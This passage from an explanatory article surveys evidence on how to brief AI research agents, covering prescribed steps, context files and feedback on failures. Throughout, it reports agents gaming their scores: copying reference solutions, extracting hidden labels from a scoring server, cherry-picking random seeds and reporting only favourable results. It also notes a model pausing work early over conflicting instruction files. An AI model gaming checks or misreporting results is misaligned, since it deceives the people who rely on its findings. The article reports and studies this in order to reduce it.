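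Redwood used a simplified version of METR's task, in which o3 only had to write a plan and the code for it. Asking o3 not to cheat barely helped, but asking it specifically not to copy the reference solution reduced gaming. In the full task, a very similar request had no effect. A prompt that works in a quick trial may therefore fail when the agent can run its code and see the score.

Wording may have such limited power because it has to work against a habit that training has strengthened. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Afterwards, the models gamed their tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. All six models that the researchers tested at both low and high reasoning settings also gamed more when they had more time to think, although for three of them the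 difference was small enough to be chance.

Explaining the purpose may also give an agent little new information, since most of Prasad and colleagues' agents had usually noticed the problem themselves.

### How often agents cheat in real research

Tasks designed to tempt an agent probably exaggerate how often it would cheat in ordinary work. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures gives a figure for work closer to real research. Following an earlier experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, Claude tried to train other models out of undesirable behaviour such as deception or flattery. It searched the literature, proposed methods, trained the models and tested them on public benchmarks.

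Anthropic barred Claude from simply training the other models to copy its own good behaviour. It didn't rely on Claude to follow the rules, so a second agent read every method before it ran. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. These included getting test answers and reporting only favourable results.

The true rate could be higher, since the reviewer may have missed some attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the reviewer caught most of them, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The study also didn't compare different briefs, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed to the low rate.

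Anthropic had also kept some benchmarks hidden from Claude. The best methods worked on those too, and on larger models than the ones Claude had used. These results are stronger evidence that the gains were real than the low rate of cheating is, because a method can fit the public tests without any cheating and still be useless elsewhere.

Claude's search was narrow. For flattery, 98% of its proposals relied on one published technique, which it refined repeatedly. But across the ten failures, its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Small refinements can evidently work well when the known method is good and the score measures roughly what the researchers care about.

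### What the purpose can do and what it can't

A stated purpose is probably most useful when an agent has to choose between several honest experiments. If it knows that the lab is deciding whether to pay for human-written solutions, it can see that raising a 2-point gain to 2.3 points is unlikely to affect the decision, while testing a second set of problems might. The agent could also notice and report that better formatting accounts for part of the gain. The robot study fits this view but didn't test it.

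Stating the purpose can also make a negative result acceptable. The brief might say, "We need to know whether this works. A reliable no is as useful to us as a yes." Nobody has tested this wording, but giving agents an honest way to finish has reduced gaming in some experiments. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a flawed task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate of gaming in large projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't do, and in a data-entry setting gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well in their programming tasks.

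Stating the purpose can't fix a score that rewards the wrong thing. If formatting inflates the mathematics score, the asker should have the agent test the model in the same well-chosen format before and after training. If the lab cares about unfamiliar problems, those problems should count for more of the score, as the denser obstacle courses did for the robot. It also seems sensible to have the agent set predictions and thresholds in advance, although the separate effect of doing so is still unknown.

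Preventing gaming requires a check that the agent can't influence. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought successful gaming close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less to work with. Giving them read-only tests preserved their ordinary performance and stopped some kinds of gaming. In the mathematics example, the agent could use a practice set without limit, while someone else keeps the final test and runs it once.

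The final test is useful even if the agent is honest. In one stream of the robot study, the agents trained a policy for longer, picked the best saved version using the same conditions that produced the final score, and reported a gain of 4.95 points. A later audit estimated that this choice had inflated the result by about 1.9 points, although no agent had broken a rule.

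## How much should a brief prescribe?

The asker can describe the result they want and let the agent decide how to reach it, or they can list the steps to follow. How much background to give is a separate decision. In the mathematics example, the asker could describe the small model, its formatting habits and last spring's failed attempt in detail, and still let the agent choose every experiment. They could also leave out all of that background and prescribe twelve numbered steps.

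The deletion experiments showed that missing facts often do serious harm, so it makes sense to include plenty of background. The evidence on procedure is more mixed. Capable agents seem to do open research better with few prescribed steps, but good procedures help with some tasks, and a brief needs to specify some steps however capable the agent is.

### Nine agents on an open problem

The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

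The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It was often wrong, and the student had to learn from its judgements anyway. The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

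Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

In the study's main comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The Claude run cost about $18,000.

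Each agent had its own isolated computer, ready-made functions for training models and the code for the researchers' own attempts. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The researchers prescribed no workflow, but they gave each agent a different starting point, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as intentionally ambiguous. For example, one agent was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight.

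### Broad directions helped

The researchers also ran a team of nine agents without starting points. These agents soon settled on similar ideas and ended with almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.69.

To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the distribution. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, about 3.2 bits. If six work on one family and the other three on a different one each, it falls to about 1.4 bits, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, which concentrated on a few families such as self-training. It stayed much higher in the team with directions.

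There was only one team of each kind, and the agents within a team shared their findings, so the difference between the teams could easily be due to luck. The starting points may have helped because they differed, or because some of them were good hints. Anthropic favours the first explanation, and the fall in entropy supports it, but a team whose agents all received the same good hint would have been a useful control.

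*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the same weakness in fully autonomous research agents, which it says have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue the nearest improvement. Someone with three agents for the mathematics question could let each choose its own experiments but ask one to focus on how to filter the solutions, another on which problems to train with, and the third on whether any gain survives a change of format.

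### Fixed workflows and ready-made ideas did worse

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which the agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. Agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow still took the agent through planning and into full training. Without the workflow, agents first designed a small experiment to check the assumption, and trained in full only if it held.

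The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. The agents made much worse progress with these than with vague directions. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and an agent committed to one of them kept using computing time after early results were bad.

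The researchers say they did not validate these findings at full scale. They describe consistent patterns over many development runs but publish no scores. Anthropic says in its summary that too much structure "hurt their progress badly", a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. Still, the explanation is plausible, because someone who writes a workflow before the first experiment can't take its result into account.

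More background, by contrast, seems to have helped. The researchers tried three ways of sharing findings between agents, and copying everything into each agent's own files worked best. Agents could then come across results they wouldn't have known to search for.

### What the freedom cost

The agents also gamed the score. In a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best.

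None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so they couldn't have banned them by name in a brief. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But the agents could score themselves on the test set as often as they liked, so even a 0.97 achieved without cheating may be somewhat too high.

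Results on new data were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its earlier score as 0.78, so nobody has reported a production test of the best method.

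The problem also suited this approach unusually well, because a server could grade every idea automatically. When success is harder to score, an agent with complete freedom has less feedback to guide it, and a person may have to prescribe more checks along the way. *The Agentic Scientist* leaves its agents free to write code and run experiments, but a controller checks their work against a list of criteria at each of four stages.

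### How OpenAI's advice changed

OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-5 includes long blocks of procedure. One has the model gather information by starting broad, running several searches in parallel, and stopping when about 70% of the top results point to the same place. Another limits the model to two tool calls.

The same guide contains early signs that prescribing procedure could backfire. The code editor Cursor had used an instruction that began "Be THOROUGH when gathering information", which worked with older models. GPT-5 was already thorough, and with this instruction it searched repeatedly on small tasks for information it already had. Cursor got better results after softening the wording.

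OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* goes much further, recommending that developers "describe the destination rather than every step". It warns that many older prompts specify too much of the procedure, a habit from when models needed more guidance to stay on track. It reserves words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions. For matters of judgement, such as when to search again, it suggests giving the model a rule for deciding.

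A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal tests on coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% while cutting total tokens by 41% to 66% and cost by 33% to 67%. OpenAI attributes such gains to removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions.

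OpenAI calls the ranges directional and says results will vary. It doesn't publish the tasks or prompts, say whether the score gains are relative or in percentage points, or separate the effect of cutting repetition from that of cutting examples. We can therefore conclude that clutter can be harmful, but we learn little about the effect of cutting useful background. In the same guide, OpenAI advises developers to keep providing domain context, hard constraints, limits on what the model may do without approval, and success criteria.

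The case for shorter prompts is less clear-cut with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says follows longer instructions better than its predecessors. According to OpenAI, the model is also more sensitive to the contents of instruction files, and may pause work early if two files conflict or one is unclear. A forgotten file in a project folder can therefore stop an overnight run even if the brief is excellent. OpenAI strongly recommends checking every file the model can read and stating which instructions take priority.

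### Why instructions get in each other's way

Models follow even easy instructions less reliably when given more of them. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) built a test called SCALEDIF from 538 questions, each with up to ten instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum word count. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. The weakest fell from 56% to 39%. If failures were independent, Llama would follow all ten in about 1.6% of its answers (0.66¹⁰).

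The test excluded direct contradictions, but some instructions were still hard to follow together. For example, writing at least 300 words without repeating any word is possible but very hard. Elder and colleagues call this a soft conflict. To measure it, they gave the model two instructions at a time and counted how often it broke at least one. They then added up the counts for all pairs and divided by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

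Elder and colleagues interpret the rise in their score as a sign that longer lists contain more conflict, which is true in the sense that they contain more pairs of instructions. Ten instructions form 45 pairs, while two form only one. The typical pair became no harder, since their formula would give a ninefold rise even if every pair were equally difficult, and the actual rise was about 8.5-fold. The score probably also overstates the tension between instructions, because it counts a pair as a conflict when one of the two is difficult by itself.

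Other experiments found even steeper declines. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 20% and 2% of the time when there were five other rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then fell sharply. These models are old and the rates are surely out of date, but several studies have found the same general pattern.

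For coding agents, the content of a rule may matter more than its surroundings. McMillan found no detectable effect from moving his comment rule within the file or splitting the instructions between several files, but compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between two of the coding tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that agents followed most of the instructions in such files, but that the instructions divided sharply into those agents followed consistently and those they never followed.

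Contradictory instructions may cause more problems for newer models because they try to follow every instruction. In an example from OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, a clinic's assistant has one rule that forbids booking an appointment without the patient's recorded consent and a later one that requires booking urgent patients immediately without contacting them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 uses up reasoning trying to reconcile such rules, whereas an earlier model might have picked one at random.

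Requirements in a research brief can conflict in ways that appear only during the run. Suppose the asker wants a small model trained only on its own correct solutions, and also wants at least 5,000 training examples, but the model solves only 4,000 problems. An agent that treats the two requirements as equal might accept incorrect solutions or borrow some from another model. The asker can prevent this by stating in the brief that the agent may use fewer examples as long as they are all the model's own correct solutions.

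### What happened when agents got a standing file

Many programmers keep instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. These context files often prescribe a procedure. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used a language model to classify the files' contents and found workflow rules in 85.4% of the repositories it studied.

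*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether the files help. It used 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file that a language model had generated. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
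|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated ones lowered it by about 2, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The developers' files did beat the generated ones by about 4 points. Generated files increased costs by 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. On 300 further tasks from well-known projects, generated files changed the success rate by only half a point and raised costs by 20%.

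The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost on the 138 tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, and its success rate hardly changed.

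Many guides recommend an overview of the project, but overviews did not help agents find the right files sooner. The context files mostly repeated what was already in the project. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, the generated files raised success by an average of 2.7%. This helps reconcile the study with the deletion experiments, which removed facts that the agent needed and often couldn't find elsewhere.

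People often quote older figures from this study. According to InfoQ (2026), the February version showed a 3% drop with generated files and a 4% gain with human-written ones, and an earlier abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* stated that context files tend to reduce success. The current version finds no significant effect from either kind of file compared with having none.

A smaller experiment had suggested that the files save time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small software changes with and without the file. With it, the median run was 28.64% shorter and produced 16.58% fewer output tokens. They didn't fully check whether the code was correct, though they inspected 50 results and found real attempts at the task.

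In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to settle the disagreement with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri examined the attempts that had nearly succeeded and found mistakes in design and programming that no fact in the file would have fixed. The experiment covered only 17 tasks, so it had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

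The file for one project included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri found this pattern afterwards, in a handful of tasks, so it is only suggestive. The warning gave the agent a fact about the project and let it decide what to do, rather than prescribing an order of tests.

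### When procedures do help

Procedures can help a lot when they contain knowledge the agent lacks. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested "skills", documents that explain how to do a particular kind of task. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, skills prepared by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Short documents did better than exhaustive ones. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the test, focused guidance of moderate length added 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation took away 2.9. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 points compared with having none. Anthropic had a similar experience with the ideas that Claude generated in advance, and the generated context files also did poorly. A procedure seems to be worth including only if it contains information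 from outside the model.

How much a brief should prescribe also depends on the difficulty of the task. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on planning and scheduling problems. Procedures written by experts improved GPT-5.4's results on hard problems and worsened them on easier ones. In some runs, the agent followed the procedure and became more confident without becoming more accurate.

*TraceML* (2026) instead looked for what agents were missing. It compared agents with people working on the same machine learning competitions and found differences in how they explored, checked their results and switched between models. The researchers then built a planning procedure to address the agents' weaknesses, and it raised scores on some of the competitions. So the finding that a fixed workflow hurts may apply mainly to generic workflows, whose steps a capable agent already knows.

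### A rule for prescribing a step

When an asker prescribes a step, they make a choice now that the agent would otherwise make later. Let *r* be the chance that the asker's choice will suit the situation the agent ends up in, and *q* the chance that the agent's own choice would. If mistakes are equally harmful either way, the asker should prescribe the step when *r* is greater than *q*.

Suppose the asker wants to specify three passes through the training data. That choice might be right 60% of the time, while an agent that watches the error fall might choose well 85% of the time, so the asker should leave the number of passes open. But if the asker knows that last spring's filter treated "12.0" and "12" as different answers, the brief should include the correction, because it is almost certainly right and the agent might overlook the problem in three runs out of ten.

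The calculation leads to four cases in which prescribing makes sense. One is **safety**, where some mistakes do more harm than others. If an agent would overwrite the original data in only 1% of runs and recovery would take 100 hours, the expected loss is one hour per run. A rule to work on a copy might add five minutes, so it is worth having even though the agent would nearly always leave the data intact without it.

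A step can be useful for **comparability** simply because every run includes it. If three agents each choose a different sensible way to score the small model, their results may be impossible to compare. A slightly worse method that all three use would be more useful to the asker.

A **known trap** is a problem that the asker has run into before or has good reason to expect. The asker knows something here that the agent doesn't, so stating the fact may work as well as giving an instruction, as with the warning about slow tests.

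When the prescribed step is the **method under test**, the agent can't improve on it without changing the question. If the lab wants to know whether training on a model's own filtered answers works, an agent that finds a better method has found something interesting but hasn't answered the lab's question. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, and heavily scripted ones, which test whether it can carry out and adapt a method it already has.

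| Reason to prescribe | Step in the mathematics example |
|---|---|
| Safety | Work on a copy of the training problems and leave the originals alone |
| Comparability | Score the model with the same script and prompt format before and after training |
| Known trap | Treat "12.0" and "12" as the same answer when filtering |
| Method under test | Train only on the small model's own solutions |

The brief can leave the learning rate, the order of experiments and the choice of a small trial run to the agent. If the asker has a hunch about one of these, the brief can present it as a hunch, for example, "We would start with the harder problems, but change this if early results are poor." That gives the agent the idea without the commitment that hurt Anthropic's agents. If the asker does prescribe a step, giving a reason can help the agent recognise when the step doesn't fit.

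Another argument for fixed steps is that people find the work easier to follow. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that fixed research cycles can also make agents more reliable, but that they make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the agent and how much from the structure. Someone who only needs a result may not mind.

### Why the right amount depends on the model

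A better model makes better choices, so *q* rises while the asker's hit rate *r* stays the same. Steps that helped an older model can therefore hold back a newer one. Cursor found roughly this with its instruction to be thorough.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested this on machine learning tasks by comparing a plain coding agent with versions that had extra search procedures, several cooperating agents and other additions, all with the same model and budget. None of the additions gave a statistically significant gain. Weaker models still benefited from hand-made workflows, but the gap closed as models became more capable. *SkillsBench* similarly found that good procedures could partly make up for using a smaller model.

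Capability alone doesn't predict which style of instructions will suit a model best, though. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrote the skill documents for 30 tasks in several styles. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did better with a document than without one, and detailed checklists didn't reliably beat general principles for either. But GPT-5.5 did best with the original documents, while DeepSeek did slightly better with the general principles.

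How much a brief should prescribe also depends on how closely the model follows instructions. A model that ignores half its instructions is less likely to carry out a bad one. GPT-6 Astra follows them more closely, so it will carry out both useful and mistaken steps more reliably. The asker can give such a model more rules but has to be surer of each.

To find how much to prescribe, OpenAI suggests starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. This is practical for a coding assistant that handles thousands of short tasks, but the asker can seldom repeat a twelve-hour research run for every paragraph of the brief. A quicker check is to give the agent an hour on a small version of the problem, once with the optional steps and once without, and read both logs. One pair of runs isn't enough to determine which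 brief scores better, but it may reveal that the agent carried out a step its own results had already made pointless.

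## What should an agent be told about what has already failed?

People usually learn about a trap, such as last spring's faulty answer filter, because an earlier attempt failed. They can give the agent a score for that attempt, a description of what happened, or a diagnosis of the cause. Giving more than the score worked better in most experiments. But agents often use accurate explanations poorly, and a wrong explanation can discourage them from trying a good idea.

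### One failed run, reported three ways

Suppose someone trained the small model on its own filtered answers and the run diverged, meaning the training error grew instead of shrinking. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was 0.0001.

| Note in the brief | What the agent can reasonably do next |
|---|---|
| "Self-training failed. The score fell from 20% to 2%." | Drop the method, or repeat it with arbitrary changes |
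| "At a learning rate of 0.0001, the training error began to rise at step 300. We haven't tried lower rates." | Try a lower rate, inspect the examples used around step 300, or cap the size of each update |
| "The learning rate was too high." | Try a lower rate |

An agent given only the score might reasonably abandon self-training. The diagnosis leads to the quickest next experiment if it is right. But if a corrupted training example caused the jump, the agent could lower the rate four times, see four more failures and conclude that the method doesn't work. The description takes more effort to use, but it lets the agent consider both explanations.

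A note such as "method X diverged at this learning rate; lower rates are untested" gives the result and where testing stopped, without diagnosing the failure. That is enough to keep the method under consideration.

A specific diagnosis of a failure narrows the next step. *TEC* (2026) collected 2,946 reflections that people wrote after failing at a problem. When they blamed the format of their answer, they planned to correct the format 57% of the time, but when they blamed an ineffective search, they planned to search better 32% of the time and to read more deeply 34% of the time.

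### From Reflexion to libraries of experience

Noah Shinn and colleagues popularised written feedback for language model agents with Reflexion in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a short reflection on the feedback and read it before trying again. The model's weights stayed the same, so anything the agent learned was in the text.

*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors. ExpeL extracts reusable insights from earlier attempts, and Voyager saves working programs as skills for later tasks. ReasoningBank distils strategies from both failures and successes, while ACE organises experience into a growing playbook. Most of these systems store general lessons, but a research agent also has to decide whether one failed experiment is a good reason not to run the next.

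### Scores alone against explained feedback

Much of the evidence comes from prompt optimisation, in which software repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise the model's score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that runs the current prompt on a few examples and collects the model's working, the scores and any messages from the evaluator, such as compiler errors. A language model uses this information to diagnose problems and rewrite the prompt. The optimiser keeps the new prompt as a candidate if it does better on the same examples.

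The GEPA paper compares its method with GRPO, which adjusts a model's weights using scores alone. Across six tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 points at first, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GEPA used about 3,900 runs per task on average, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 points to GEPA's 32.

These results don't isolate the value of explanations, because the two methods differ in almost every respect. GEPA also keeps a varied pool of prompts. When the researchers made it always rewrite the best prompt so far, its average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 to 6.1 points, even with the same feedback. TextGrad, another method that uses written feedback, improved GPT-4.1 mini half as much as GEPA did.

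In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the program that supplies a text classifier with examples and instructions. It could always see the code and scores of its earlier programs, and the researchers varied what else it could see.

| Feedback on earlier programs | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
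| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full execution logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs helped a great deal, but the summaries hardly helped at all. *MoMHa* (2026) suggests that a summary can hide which step caused the failure. Its figures are so close to these results that they probably shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

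A written account therefore isn't always better than raw evidence, but the two can work well together. *FLARE* (2026) tested both on code repair. The description was the result of running the program, and the diagnosis was the line that a separate tool flagged as the suspected cause of the fault. The table shows how often the first repair worked on two benchmarks.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
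|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Suspected faulty line | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 58.5% |

Combining the two kinds worked better than using either alone, and neither was clearly better than the other. With a larger search over repairs, the combination's lead grew to at least 6.9 points on one benchmark and 10.2 on the other.

Other comparisons also favour detail, though the gains vary widely. In *JET* (2026), adding written diagnoses to a fixed scoring procedure raised the average result on new tasks only from 0.661 to 0.687. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews a much larger effect in Fly-by-Code, a system that writes control programs for simulated flying robots. The system succeeded in 31.7% of trials when it was given only the final outcome, 48.3% when it also had execution logs, and 75% when it could look for evidence itself.

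Details about failures can also mislead an agent. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent wrote better prompts when it saw only the overall score than when it saw its attempts at individual validation problems, because the details led it to overfit to those problems. Someone who lists the twelve test questions that the small model got wrong may get a model that improves on those questions but not at mathematics in general, so examples of failures should come from a practice set.

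### What a record was worth to research agents

Research agents seem to benefit from a record of their earlier trials. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten Claude Opus 4.7 agents improve the training of a language model that had to fit into 16 megabytes. Each trial left a record of the idea, the code change, the score and the time taken. If the trial crashed, the record also included the error message and the line of code responsible.

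In one run of 200 trials, the agents could read these records. In another, they saw only the current best score and its trial number. The agents with the records found 16 improvements, compared with 3 for the agents without them. They also exceeded the evaluation time limit in 19.0% of trials, compared with 61.5%. There was only one run of each kind, and the agents without the records couldn't read about past successes or failures, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to word a failure.

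In a longer run, one change scored well but made the program 2,056 bytes too large. If it had been recorded only as "rejected", work on the idea might have ended there. Because the record gave the exact excess, an agent could free enough space to make the change fit, and the new version scored slightly better.

Wei and colleagues built a more elaborate record. Each entry in their library pairs the original evidence (the situation, the idea, the action and the outcome) with a lesson in three parts:

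- the conditions in which the finding applies
- the finding itself, limited to what the evidence supports
- what it implies for spending more on similar experiments

Before running a full experiment, the agent retrieves the relevant entries from the library and judges whether they are enough to decide whether to pursue, revise or reject the idea. If they aren't, it identifies the missing fact and runs a pilot experiment, limited to two minutes, to find it. The results of both pilots and full experiments go into the library.

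The researchers tested the system on 25 machine learning topics, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent and a language model as the judge. They also tested it with one part removed at a time.

| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.674 |
| Original evidence without the lessons | 0.649 |
| No pilot experiments | 0.565 |
| No library | 0.506 |
| AutoResearchClaw, the best competing system | 0.596 |

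The biggest gain over AutoResearchClaw was in whether the conclusions followed from the results, which rose from 0.442 to 0.582. The full system also used 11.4% fewer tokens, despite running pilots and writing lessons.

Most of the library's benefit apparently came from the evidence itself. The lessons added only 0.025, and some of that could be chance, since four runs of the full system on a single topic ranged from about 0.68 to 0.77. The whole library's effect may also be exaggerated. Without the library, the system did worse than AutoResearchClaw, perhaps because its other parts were designed to work with the library.

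The library also started empty for each topic, so agents learned only from their own recent experiments. Wei and colleagues leave transferring lessons between projects to future work and warn that it could do harm. A person who describes last spring's failure in a brief is attempting such a transfer.

### Two projects that criticism didn't rescue

Agents can receive detailed, accurate criticism and still continue in a poor direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that can warn, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for tabular data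 has become less accurate on new data.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate GPU credit. They could request reviews from a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

They did almost all of the engineering themselves, but the human reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1.

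The sub-agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found. In the detector project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests. It then argued that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. The sub-agent objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", and the human reviewer called the same conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had about 110 hours left when it rejected the last approach, but it never looked for a fundamentally new one.

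The other agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods. After the first gave some positive results, it ignored the others and stopped exploring at five hours. It responded to a harsh early review by running stronger experiments, and a comparison with a rival method later overturned its main claim. More often, both agents answered serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

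Kirgis and colleagues think the presentation of the reviews was part of the problem. The reviews mixed serious faults with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. A brief that lists past problems could have the same weakness, so the writer should specify which problem made the earlier attempt fail.

The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reported much the same failures. The Codex agent did find a dataset with real changes over time or between settings, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. The Codex agent also spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, while both Claude agents left more than half of their budgets unused.

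Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't stop and report that the project had failed, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. A software fault restarted the detector agent 14 times and the other agent five times, and each restart lost some context. Stronger models have since replaced both models tested, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further experiments with newer ones.

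### Why correct feedback may not be enough

Models resist correction on simpler tasks too. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had models retry questions up to ten times. A second model, given the correct answer and sometimes the full solution, explained each mistake without revealing the answer.

Explanations in the feedback helped a lot. With them, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" But every model did worse than it could have if it had used all the feedback. For 63% to 100% of the questions Claude 3.7 never got right, depending on the task, the feedback was sound and the model failed to use it.

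The researchers could not explain why. A model's confidence in its first answer didn't predict the problem, and neither did its likely familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. Performance improved when the software generated 25 new answers and discarded any the model had already tried, though it still fell short. These models are now old, but a script could apply the same remedy by blocking runs that use settings the brief rules out.

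Seeing failed work can also lead a model to make similar mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models one or two wrong solutions before asking for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%, even though the prompt included an instruction to check each solution first. On one set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5% after it saw one wrong solution, while GPT-5's hardly changed (88.8% to 88.1%). On another set, GPT-5 lost nearly six points.

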